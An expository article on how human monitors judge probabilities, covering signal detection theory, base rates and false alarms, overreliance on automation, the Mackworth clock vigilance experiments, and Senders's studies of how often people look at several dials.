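# People as probability judges in monitoring tasks: what the early experiments found about overreliance on displays and reactions to false alarms

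## What a monitor has to estimate, and how the estimates are scored

In the psychology of work, monitoring means watching instruments or automatic equipment for rare events that require action. The person watching is called the monitor. Radar operators, airline pilots, anaesthetists and power-station control-room staff all do this work. Psychologists have run experiments on monitors since the radar watches of the 1940s, and by the 1980s and 1990s they were using simulated cockpits and alarm panels.

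Besides staying alert, a monitor has to estimate how likely it is that something has gone wrong, how soon to look again, and whether the alarm now sounding is true. Monitors mostly make these estimates without putting them into words. A person who stops checking a machine has not necessarily made a mistake, because the machine may fail so rarely that checking it wastes time, and the person may know that. Whether stopping was an error depends on what the person should have estimated and done. To settle that, psychologists needed a way to score monitors' judgments, and they took most of it from the engineering of electronic signals.

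### Readings, alarms and diagnoses

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant watches dials for pressure, temperature, flow and tank level, with a warning light above them. Such a display can give the operator three forms of information. A raw reading is a number, such as a pressure of 6.2 bar, and the operator has to judge whether it is unusual for the current load and time of day. With an alarm, a machine has already compared the reading with a cut-off. If the light comes on below 5 bar, the operator knows that the pressure is low, but not whether it is 4.9 bar or 1 bar. A diagnosis names a cause, such as a leak in the feed line, and that inference may be wrong even when all the readings it is based on are correct.

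An operator who can see the dials as well as the alarm light can check one against the other. Sometimes the operator has only the alarm and must decide from what they know of its past accuracy. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as examples.

Whichever form the information takes, each occasion ends in one of four ways. Reporting a real leak is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a leak when there is none is a false alarm, and staying quiet when there is none is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of leaks that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without a leak on which the operator reports one. Both rates are needed to describe performance. The percentage of correct answers is not enough, because an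 operator who never reports anything is right 99.9% of the time when leaks occur in one case per thousand.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which dates from the early 1950s, explains why errors occur and separates two reasons for them. It treats the evidence on any occasion as a single quantity that tends to be higher when the event is present. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with made-up figures for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes give pressures from 0 to 40, and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. The two groups form humped curves that overlap between 10 and 40, so a reading in that range can come from either kind of eye.

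Someone has to choose the criterion, or cut-off, which is the amount of evidence a person or machine requires before reporting an event. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), a second article by the same three psychologists, uses the same example to compare different cut-offs. A cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the diseased eyes but wrongly flags half of the healthy ones. A cut-off of 35 flags very few healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones. No cut-off eliminates both errors, because moving it to reduce one always increases the other.

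Sensitivity depends on how far apart the two curves lie, not on the cut-off. The usual measure is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the curves divided by their common spread. An experimenter can calculate it from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, assuming that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Swets and his co-authors give an example from mammography. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. With the cut-off lowered to 2%, the figures might be 95 and 50. The first pair gives a d′ of about 1.68 and the second about 1.64, so the radiologist's ability to tell tumours from healthy tissue has hardly changed, but the radiologist has become more willing to say yes. Likewise, when a monitor starts to miss more events, an experimenter needs the false-alarm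 rate to tell whether the monitor has become less able to detect them or only more reluctant to report them.

The two measures apply to machines as well as people. The chapter *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes the theory as a common way to evaluate human operators, automatic detectors and the two combined.

### Where the criterion ought to sit

The theory also gives a best position for the criterion, a result Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. That position is expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event is present divided by its probability if the event is absent. On the glaucoma graph, the ratio is the height of the curve for people with glaucoma divided by the height of the curve for people without it. It is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at 20.

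Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out the derivation, which is short. Reporting a leak brings the value of a hit if the leak is there and the value of a false alarm, usually negative, if it is not. Keeping quiet brings the value of a miss or of a correct rejection. On average, reporting is the better choice when the odds of a leak, given the evidence, are at least as high as a certain ratio of stakes. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, breaks those odds into the odds before the evidence came in, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Rearranged, the rule is to report the event when the likelihood ratio reaches

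**[P(no event) ÷ P(event)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] ÷ [V(hit) − V(miss)]**

where P stands for probability and V for value.

The first bracket is the odds against the event, calculated from the base rate, which is how often the event occurs regardless of any reading or alarm. Rarer events raise the criterion. The rest of the formula is a ratio that represents the stakes. Its numerator is how much better it is to be right than mistaken when nothing is wrong, for instance the money saved by avoiding a needless shutdown. Its denominator is the same difference when something is wrong. The worse the consequences of a miss, the larger the denominator and the lower the criterion.

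If leaks and non-leaks are equally common, and being right about a leak matters twice as much, the formula gives a lenient criterion of one half. If the stakes are equal and leaks make up a third of cases, it gives 2. In real monitoring both factors tend to be extreme, with the rarity of leaks raising the criterion and the importance of catching them lowering it. With one leak per thousand cases, the odds against a leak are 999 to 1, but if being right about a leak matters 500 times as much as being right about its absence, the criterion is only about 2. Landy says baggage screeners and radiologists face this combination, since bombs and tumours are rare and missing one is disastrous, and adds that people seem poorly equipped to find the best criterion when the probabilities are far from even.

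The base rate matters more when the evidence is weaker. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad and one observation in a thousand is an event. A monitor with excellent evidence, a d′ of 4, should set the cut-off about 3.7 standard deviations above the average for non-events, and will then catch about 61% of events. With a d′ of 1, the best cut-off is more than six standard deviations above the average even for real events, so in practice the monitor should never report anything. An observer who saw only the resulting misses would probably attribute them to inattention.

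Designers also choose a criterion when they set the level at which an alarm sounds, and they can get it wrong in the same way. Swets and colleagues give the example of early HIV tests. The makers set the cut-offs to keep tainted blood out of donations, where a false positive wastes one pint of blood. Laboratories then used the same cut-offs to diagnose people, even though a false positive would frighten a patient, and used them for groups with vastly different infection rates.

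### Why most alarms for rare events are false

A monitor facing an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. That number is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, and it can be startlingly low for a very good detector. Consider one that catches 99% of events and sounds wrongly on 1% of non-events (a d′ of about 4.65), where one case in a thousand is an event. Over 100,000 cases the outcomes are these:

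| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 98,901 correct rejections | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, which is 9%. The detector errs on only a small fraction of non-events, but there are 999 non-events for every event, so false alarms far outnumber hits. Before an alarm, the odds of an event are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies those odds by 99, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which raises them to only about 1 to 10. An alarm is therefore very informative, because it raises the probability of an event about ninetyfold, but it is still probably false. If one case in a hundred were an event, exactly half of the same detector's alarms would be true, and if one case in ten were, about 92% would be.

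Police in Cardiff had this problem in 2017, when they scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans for persons of interest. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them. Only 7% of the flags were correct, even though the software wrongly flagged just roughly 1.4% of the crowd. Similarly, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

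In the table, an event is present in only one silent case in 98,902, so an operator who takes silence to mean safety will almost never be wrong. A low base rate makes silence more believable while making alarms less so. Manzey and colleagues observe that operators can learn from experience how often alarms and silences are correct, because they see how each turns out, but they can't see the equipment's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

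A warning system can be well set even if most of its alarms are false. By the formula, the operator should act on an alarm that is 9% likely to be true if being right about a leak is worth at least about ten times as much as being right about its absence. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, run a similar calculation for the shepherd boy of the fable. They conclude that he should have called the villagers out even at a 10% chance of a wolf, although as many as nine in ten of his calls might then have been false.

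### Calibration, overreliance and the need for a standard

If a monitor states probabilities, one can score them directly. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated operator puts the chance of a leak at one in ten, there should be a leak on about a tenth of those occasions. An operator who believes that the alarm in the table is 99% certain to mean a leak, because it catches 99% of leaks, is badly calibrated. Good calibration alone is not enough, because someone who answers "one in a thousand" in every case, whatever the dials read, will be perfectly calibrated in this plant but have no sensitivity.

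Most monitors never state a probability, so the experimenter has to infer their estimate from whether they look and whether they respond at once or finish something else first. This is difficult because the best criterion for responding depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Someone who ignores an alarm may think it is false, or may think it is possibly true but not worth the interruption. Experimenters therefore often fix the stakes with money. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) paid bonuses and charged penalties for a tracking task and for quick responses to warnings. When few of the warnings were true, people mostly responded slowly, which was close to the best they could do given the payments.

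Overreliance means depending on a display or machine more than its accuracy and the stakes justify. Suppose an operator relies on a leak alarm and has not looked at the pressure dial for an hour. Whether this is overreliance depends on how often the alarm misses a leak, what a leak would do, and what else needed attention during that hour. If a leak then occurred, that would not prove overreliance, since even the best policy will sometimes miss one. Similarly, complacency means checking a machine less often than an appropriate standard requires, so calling an operator complacent is meaningless until someone has specified the standard.

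Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish two errors in using automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered the base rate when trading false alarms against misses. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each error. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and it ran aground without the crew intervening. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit. The crew's overreliance is hard to excuse on any plausible figures, because it is easy to check a ship's position by a second method. Whether the mill operators were wrong is less clear without knowing how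 well the controllers worked.

Misuse and disuse can both begin with a wrong estimate. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, a chapter from 2002, lists among their causes misjudging the value of doing a job automatically or manually. Either fault can involve compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) or reliance in the narrow sense (not checking while it is silent). Whether an operator's behavior is a fault depends on how much each kind of correct judgment is worth. Ignoring the 9% alarms is disuse if being right about a leak is worth fifty times as much as being right about its absence, but it is the correct policy if being right about a leak is worth only five times as much.

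## Waiting for rare signals: the Mackworth clock and the role of expectation

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on, according to the National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *Individual Differences in Performance on an Auditory Vigilance Task* (Belton, 1958) describes the practical question as how long a radar watch should last.

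### The clock test

Mackworth's laboratory version of the watch, published in 1948, used a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface in small jumps once a second. Occasionally it made a double jump, which the person watching had to report. io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 double jumps per half-hour, while Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 in 20 minutes. Vigilance researchers call the rare event a signal, and by either count, at most about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

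In the main version, people watched for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Misses rose from about 15% of signals to 25% in one laboratory, and from around 30% to nearly half in the other two.

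*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies and found that when the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals gave bigger losses, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue. Since Mackworth's pointer moved, eye fatigue may account for some of his result.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break after the first half-hour brought performance back to its starting level. People who had to listen for a telephone call while they watched did worse overall, but they improved sharply an hour in, when the caller urged them to try harder.

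### The monitor as a forecaster

A monitor who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have learned that signals are rare. Deese proposed in 1955 that monitors keep a kind of running average of past signals and use it to predict how many are still to come. Expecting fewer signals raises the monitor's criterion for reporting one, so detections and false alarms should both fall, as they generally do in vigilance experiments.

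The usual procedure makes such a decline likely. Teichner pointed out that experimenters generally gave people a short practice session in which signals came much more often than in the main session. People would therefore start the watch overestimating how often signals would come, and spend the first part of it correcting that estimate.

Colquhoun and Baddeley studied the effect of practice in 1964. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists their experiment among several in which people practised with either frequent or rare signals before a main session with a high or low signal rate. Those who had practised with frequent signals did better in the main session at either rate. A misleading practice session can thus affect performance long after it ends. The result also suggests that people revise their expectations slowly, because practice would soon stop influencing a monitor who quickly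 learned the true rate.

In a later experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the signal rate. They showed a row of six discs every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one slightly larger disc. Signals made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. People who saw more signals had more hits and also more false alarms, as they would if they had adopted a more lenient criterion. The criterion became stricter as the session went on, especially where signals were rare, but sensitivity averaged over the signal rates did not change.

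Whether monitors are wrong to become stricter depends on where the criterion should be. In 1969, Williges compared monitors with an ideal observer, an imaginary monitor who knows the true base rate and sets the criterion by the formula given earlier. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites this work to support the view that monitors become stricter because their expectations become more rational.

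Made-up figures show how much an ideal observer's detections could fall for this reason alone. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2 and all correct answers are worth the same. If the monitor learned in practice to expect a signal in half of all cases, the best criterion is a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If only one case in ten is a signal in the main session, the best criterion rises to 9, and the monitor catches 46% of signals, with false alarms on about 2% of the other cases. This change raises the share of correct answers in the main session from 84% to 93%, although a graph of detections alone would look like a collapse in performance.

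Williges used these same two rates in a follow-up, *Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring* (1973). Forty-eight people watched a glowing panel for an hour, reporting long changes in brightness (the signals) and ignoring short ones. Signals made up a tenth of the changes for one group and half for another, while for a third group the proportion rose from a tenth to a half during the session. The familiar decline appeared when the proportion stayed at a tenth, whether long and short changes were easy or harder to tell apart. The group with the rising proportion detected a share of signals between those of the other two groups.

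Craig suggested that monitors follow a simpler rule than the ideal observer's, known as probability matching, in which they adjust their reporting until they make as many reports as there are signals. In 1978 he reanalysed 30 published studies and found that people typically began by making more reports than there were signals, then cut back towards one report per signal. In the example above, a monitor who matched would catch about 61% of signals and be right 92% of the time. The ideal observer would make only about six reports for every ten signals and be right just one percentage point more often.

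Monitors may not forecast this well. Teichner thought the usual procedures were unlikely to let people form even moderately good estimates of how probable signals were. Mackworth told one group to expect more signals after the first hour, when an aircraft on a second display would supposedly enter a danger zone. According to Shalev, this made no difference to their performance. If expectations matter, they seem to come more from experience than from instructions.

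Experience can also mislead people who monitor displays. Without feedback, they don't know about the signals they have missed, so a miss looks like a stretch with no signal. Each miss can lower their estimate of the signal rate and make the next miss more likely. Someone who began by sensibly lowering an estimate that was too high could end up with one that is too low. Consistent with this, Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline in detection.

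### Fatigue and limited attention

Expectation does not easily explain why a break restored performance in Mackworth's experiment, since half an hour away from the clock gives observers no new information about how often the pointer jumps. It also does not explain why drugs help. In 2002, Grottick and Higgins found a vigilance decrement in rats and reversed it with nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine.

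The main alternative explanation is that watching takes effort and people cannot keep it up. Grier, Warm and colleagues defended this view in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), against a proposal that monitors stop making an effort and carry on mindlessly. They measured how much mental work and stress people felt during vigilance tasks, and attributed the decrement to limits on effortful attention. Experiments by Scerbo and colleagues in 1987 fit this explanation. When items appear at regular intervals, a monitor can rest briefly between them. When they made the intervals irregular, people had to watch continuously and performed worse.

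If attention declines, sensitivity may fall. Two studies from 1963 were among the first to test this with signal detection theory, and they disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that time on watch made the criterion stricter, although detections did not decline in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved continuously except for occasional brief pauses. They found that sensitivity (d′) fell, even when people knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice task, where the criterion plays no part, so expectation cannot account for that result.

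In 1965 Jane Mackworth asked people to spot occasional brighter flashes in a series, and found that their sensitivity (d′) fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Three years later she compared a sweeping clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used, and found that sensitivity declined only with the sweeping clock. The decrement in the original clock test may therefore have come more from a change in people's criterion for responding than from a loss of ability to see the double jump.

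### Which tasks show which effect

In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies drew on such findings to classify tasks by pace and by whether the monitor has to remember a standard. In a successive task, the monitor compares each item with something no longer present, such as when judging whether a tone is louder than the earlier ones. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is present at once. In the studies they reviewed, monitors lost sensitivity only when the task was successive and items came about every two and a half seconds or faster.

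Parasuraman tested this in an experiment published in 1979. People listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some listened for a faint tone within a burst of noise (a simultaneous task), and others for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones (a successive task). Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so everyone probably became stricter about reporting a signal. Only the group that listened for the louder tone at the faster rate also became less sensitive to the signal.

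By then Swets, reviewing the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, had concluded that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion as time passed. This shift often explained the whole decline in detections and almost always explained part of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by around 20%.

See and colleagues came to a different view in 1995, after pooling 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The drop in sensitivity from the first period of a session to the last, measured relative to the variability of the scores, averaged 0.73, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. Pace still mattered, but its effect depended on the task. When people compared a physical quantity such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. It grew to about 0.5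 when they looked for a symbol, such as a particular digit, without having to remember an earlier item. A faster pace made the loss slightly smaller when they judged a physical quantity without a remembered standard, or compared a symbol with one they had to remember.

### Lapses and missing false alarms

Some of the sensitivity losses that See and colleagues counted may be measurement errors. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms, and Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this makes a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose hits fall from 85% in the first half of a session to 70% in the second, with no false alarms in either. d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, so the experimenter substitutes a small number, the same one for both halves. The calculated d′ then drops by about 0.5, but the monitor may only have become more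 cautious, since a false-alarm rate that was already zero could not fall.

To avoid this, Thomson's group gave people a task with tempting wrong answers. People watched a series of words and reported four-legged animals. For some of them, animals without four legs appeared as often as the real targets. Sensitivity fell in an analysis of all the responses together. When the researchers compared the targets only with the tempting wrong answers, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds in 2017. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored much of the literature, and consider it unwarranted to claim that sensitivity never falls in vigilance tasks.

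A monitor can also miss a signal by looking away or thinking of something else. During such a lapse the monitor makes no hits and no false alarms, which in the usual calculations looks like a mixture of a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani separated lapses from the other two by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it at each strength. A less sensitive monitor has a flatter curve, and a stricter one has a curve shifted towards stronger signals. A monitor who lapses misses some signals however strong they are. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to a large earlier experiment, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

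The most recent evidence favours a shift in criterion over a loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a continuous stream of images, most of them for 1.64 seconds and one in ten for 2.04 seconds. People had to judge every image as short or long, so the researchers could tell a "short" answer from a failure to answer. Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion rose (a slope of 0.068, with a standard error of 0.016), while the slope for d′, −0.022, was indistinguishable from zero. Failures to answer became more common but did not drive the change in criterion. This task should be prone to a loss of sensitivity under the 1977 classification, because the images come at more than 35 a minute and people must judge each one against a remembered duration. Unlike in ordinary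 watchkeeping, however, people were responding constantly.

The most reliable finding about the vigilance decrement across these experiments is that observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity probably also falls in some fast tasks that rely on memory, but by less than the older calculations suggest.

### What a display should do about rarity

High stakes can cancel the effect of rarity on the best criterion. In the example with a d′ of 2, if being right about a signal is worth nine times as much as being right about its absence, the monitor should keep catching 84% of signals and accept a 16% false-alarm rate. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay were in a similar position. They were right to think that blips were rare, but this would not have justified reporting fewer doubtful ones, because a missed submarine was free to attack Allied ships, whereas a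 false report would mostly have wasted time.

A designer can make the base rate matter less by making signals easier to see. Longer signals also help, up to about four seconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline at all if the signal stays in view, which supports keeping warnings on the screen until someone answers them. Rest breaks address fatigue and lapses, which a clearer signal may not fix.

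Experimenters can also change what monitors expect. Garvey and colleagues showed in 1959 that people detect more real signals when the experimenter mixes in artificial ones. This deliberately makes monitors overestimate how often real signals occur, and it probably causes some extra false alarms. It can still be worthwhile where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

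## When to look again: Senders's experiments with several dials

The people in the vigilance experiments had one display and could watch it continuously. A pilot or plant operator has many displays and can look at only one at a time, so some dial always goes unwatched. Leaving a dial unwatched is an error only if it lasts too long. The psychologist John Senders spent much of the 1950s and 1960s working out how long an operator can safely look away from a dial.

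Senders started from the idea that people look at a dial to reduce their uncertainty about it. Just after a look, the monitor knows where the pointer is. The pointer keeps moving, so the range of places it could be widens until the monitor looks again. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, added that uncertainty also grows because the monitor gradually forgets the last reading. They proposed that the monitor looks again when the total uncertainty passes a critical level.

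### A simple rule for fast and slow dials

Senders took his first rule for how often to look at a dial from communications engineering. The bandwidth of a signal is the highest frequency at which it varies, in cycles per second. Claude Shannon had proved that evenly spaced readings at twice that frequency are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. A dial with bandwidth W therefore needs 2W looks per second, which is one look every ten seconds for a bandwidth of 0.05 and one every second for a bandwidth of 0.5.

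The rule also gives an estimate of how many dials one person can handle. In the experiments Senders knew of, a look at an aircraft-type instrument took about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes. That allows 2.5 looks per second, so a monitor can keep up with dials whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 cycles per second. Even below that load, two dials will sometimes need a look at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. The monitor may then miss an event on the waiting dial, however hard they try.

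However, 2W is the right number of looks for someone who wants to reproduce every movement of the pointer, and most people monitoring a dial only want to know whether the reading has left its safe range. Senders and colleagues acknowledged this, and explained that the early results fitted the rule because all the dials varied by the same amount and had the same limits. Then the number of looks should be proportional to bandwidth even if the monitor only cares about the limits. If one dial's limit lay far outside its usual range, that dial would need fewer looks than an equally fast one that often came close to its limit.

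### Forecasting from the last reading

The 1966 report therefore includes a second rule, worked out by Elkind, for a monitor who wants to know when a pointer goes over a limit. Suppose the pointer varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the monitor has just read the value Y. How long that reading stays useful depends on the autocorrelation ρ(τ), the correlation between the signal now and the signal a time τ later. This correlation starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as τ increases.

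The best forecast of the later value is ρ(τ) times Y, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²). Immediately after the look, the forecast is Y, with no error. Much later, the reading is no longer useful, so the forecast is zero, the pointer's long-run average, and the standard deviation of the error is σ, the same as the pointer's own.

The monitor also has to choose a tolerated risk, such as a 1% chance that the pointer is over the limit, L. The next look is due when

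**ρ(τ)Y + nσ√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L**

where n is the number of standard deviations that leaves the tolerated risk in the upper tail of a bell curve. For a risk of 1%, n is about 2.33.

In this example, the limit is 2σ and the autocorrelation decays exponentially, falling to about 37% after one time constant. If the monitor reads 0, the first term disappears and √(1 − ρ²) must equal 2 ÷ 2.33, or 0.86. The next look is then due when ρ has fallen to about 0.51, after 0.67 time constants. If the monitor reads 1σ, halfway to the limit, the next look is due when ρ has fallen to 0.88, after 0.13 time constants. The table adds two readings and converts the waits to seconds for a signal with a time constant of one minute.

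| Last reading | ρ when the next look is due | Wait in time constants | Wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1σ | 0.25 | 1.38 | 83 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 40 |
| 1σ | 0.88 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 1.5σ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2 |

The formula assumes that only high readings are dangerous, which is why the monitor can wait so long after a reading of −1σ. If there were also a lower limit at −2σ, a reading of −1σ would be as worrying as one of 1σ.

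Sometimes the monitor never needs to look again. The pointer in the example is above the limit only 2.3% of the time. After a reading of 0, the chance that it is over the limit rises towards 2.3% and levels off, so a monitor who tolerates a 3% risk never has to look again. After a reading of 1σ, the same monitor would have to look again after 0.29 time constants.

Ignoring a dial indefinitely can thus be correct, but only if the tolerated risk suits the stakes and the pointer keeps behaving as it did before. The formula does not account for a broken dial or a change in the process. It also covers only the chance that the pointer is over the limit at a given moment. A pointer can go over and come back between two looks, so someone who has to catch every crossing must look more often.

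### Three students and six dials

In 1964 Senders's group tested the simple rule on five high-school students. Each student watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48, and pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer went more than 40 units from zero in either direction. The bandwidths added up to 1.20, which Senders estimated was almost a full load. The students practised for an hour a day over ten days. They expected bonuses for accuracy, but the researchers gave them out at random and never told the students how well they were doing.

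A camera then filmed each student's eyes for about ten minutes at 12 frames per second. One dial failed during the first student's recording, and the camera ran at the wrong speed for another student. The recordings of the other three students were fully usable and captured about 4,000 looks in total.

On film, two looks in a row at the same dial appear as one long look. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that each look goes to a dial at random, with probability proportional to its bandwidth. The fastest dial had 40% of the total bandwidth, so 40% of the looks at it would be followed by another look at it. The correction raised its average from 0.49 to 0.82 looks per second. The table compares the corrected averages with the 2W rule.

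| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks per second under the 2W rule | Looks per second by the students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The students looked more often at faster dials, as Senders expected, but the difference was smaller than the rule predicts. The line that best fits the corrected averages has a slope of 1.34 instead of 2. The students looked at the slowest dial every four or five seconds, although one look every 17 seconds would have been enough, and looked at the fastest dial slightly too rarely.

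This pattern departs from the forecasting rule. For signals of the same shape with the same limits, the rule sets the wait between looks at the same number of time constants, so a dial that moves 16 times more slowly should get a sixteenth as many looks. The slowest dial moved 16 times more slowly than the fastest but got about a quarter as many looks.

### Why the slow dials got too many looks

Senders had found a steeper slope, 2.4, in a 1954 experiment with four dials and five participants, who trained for 30 hours. At first they too watched the slow dials too much and the fast ones too little, but they corrected this within about five hours. The 1964 students had ten hours of practice, so inexperience is probably not the explanation.

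Senders and colleagues offered several other explanations, one of which was forgetting. The two slowest dials needed to be read only every 10 to 17 seconds, and by then a student who had read several other dials might no longer remember the last reading. The 1954 experiment had no dials that slow. If forgetting was the cause, looking early was reasonable, because a student who could not remember whether a pointer stood at 0 or at 1σ could not safely wait as long as a reading of 0 would allow.

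The signals may also have been too predictable. The researchers had made them by adding up many regular waves, and the pointers seemed to swing like pendulums. The students could perhaps see how fast a pointer was moving as well as where it was, which in theory halves the number of looks needed. The pointers may also have varied by different amounts. If the fastest one varied a little less than the others, it would have approached its limit less often and needed fewer looks.

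To test the effect of predictability, the group repeated the experiment with signals from a random-noise generator. They analysed data from two students, and the averages gave a slope of about 1.5, closer to the theory. These students looked away from the dials only about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 5% in the earlier experiments, and said the new signals were much harder to monitor. They still looked too often at the slow dials. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two students, but it suggests that predictable signals partly caused the shortfall on the fast dials, and that something else, perhaps forgetting, caused the extra looks at the slow ones.

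Two more experiments in the report tested whether people match how much they look at a display to the information it provides. In one, the researchers made two pointers move almost together, with a correlation of 0.9. Anyone who knew this could read one dial and predict the other with less than half the usual error. But the five students gave the two dials only about 7% less total attention than two unrelated dials would have needed, and only one student noticed the connection.

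In the other experiment, the group replaced one continuous dial with an indicator that showed only whether the signal was over the limit. The indicator gives a monitor less information, because a signal just below the limit looks the same as one far below it. Under the forecasting rule, a monitor should therefore look again sooner than after a dial reading of 0. One student looked at the indicator more often than at the dial it replaced, but three of the other four looked at it much less. These three may have found the indicator easier to read, or they may have treated "not over the limit" as "safe for now".

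### Forecasting, or noticing movement?

Senders could film people's eyes but could not record where the pointers were at the same time, so he could not check whether people looked sooner after a worrying reading. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) made this check in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with the same bandwidths as in 1964 and pressed the spacebar when a pointer crossed a dashed line.

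The average number of looks at each dial closely matched Senders's results. Without the correction for repeated looks, the slopes were between 0.61 and 0.68 over the seven videos, compared with 0.61 for Senders's six-dial experiments combined. (These figures are not comparable with the corrected slope of 1.34. On uncorrected counts, the 2W rule would predict a slope of about 1.2 for these six dials.)

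The close match is surprising because the new participants had practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, while Senders's had practised for ten hours with six. Senders believed that monitors had to learn how fast each signal usually varied before they could divide their attention sensibly. The new participants had little time to learn this, and their division of attention changed only slightly from the first video to the last.

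The eye tracker showed that participants were responding to what the pointers were doing at the time. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away, which roughly fits the forecasting rule. But they also tended to look at any fast-moving pointer, even one moving away from the line, when a forecaster would usually have less reason to look. Eisma and colleagues suspected that participants were seeing the movement out of the corner of their eye.

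Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this by hiding every dial except the one the participant was looking at. Thirty-three people watched 60-second versions of the same videos, with and without the other dials in view. Hiding the other dials reduced the uncorrected slope from 0.47 to 0.095, which means that people then looked at fast and slow dials almost equally often. They also caught 31% of crossings instead of 47% and made about half as many false presses.

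During a one-minute video, people did learn something about the hidden dials and gradually spent more of their time on the fast ones. With many hours of practice they might have relied more on this knowledge, as Senders's participants perhaps did. But some of what Senders took for learned expectation was probably movement catching the eye. He had tried to prevent this by placing the dials about 12 degrees apart and using thin pointers. Yet in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could almost perfectly distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart, even when looking as much as 40 degrees away from the dial.

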